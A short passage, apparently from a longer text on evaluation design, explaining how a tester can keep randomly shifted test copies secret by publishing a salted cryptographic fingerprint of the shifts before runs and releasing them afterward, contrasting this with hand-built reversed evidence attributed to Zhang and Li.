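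With shifted copies, the tester can publish the program that makes them and keep only the random shifts secret. To show that nobody chose the shifts after seeing the results, the tester can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list of shifts before the runs. The list should include a long random key so that nobody can recover the shifts by trying likely values. After the check, the tester can release the list and draw new shifts for the next check in seconds. Reversed evidence like the kind Zhang and Li built by hand takes much longer to replace, so there is more reason to keep it private.
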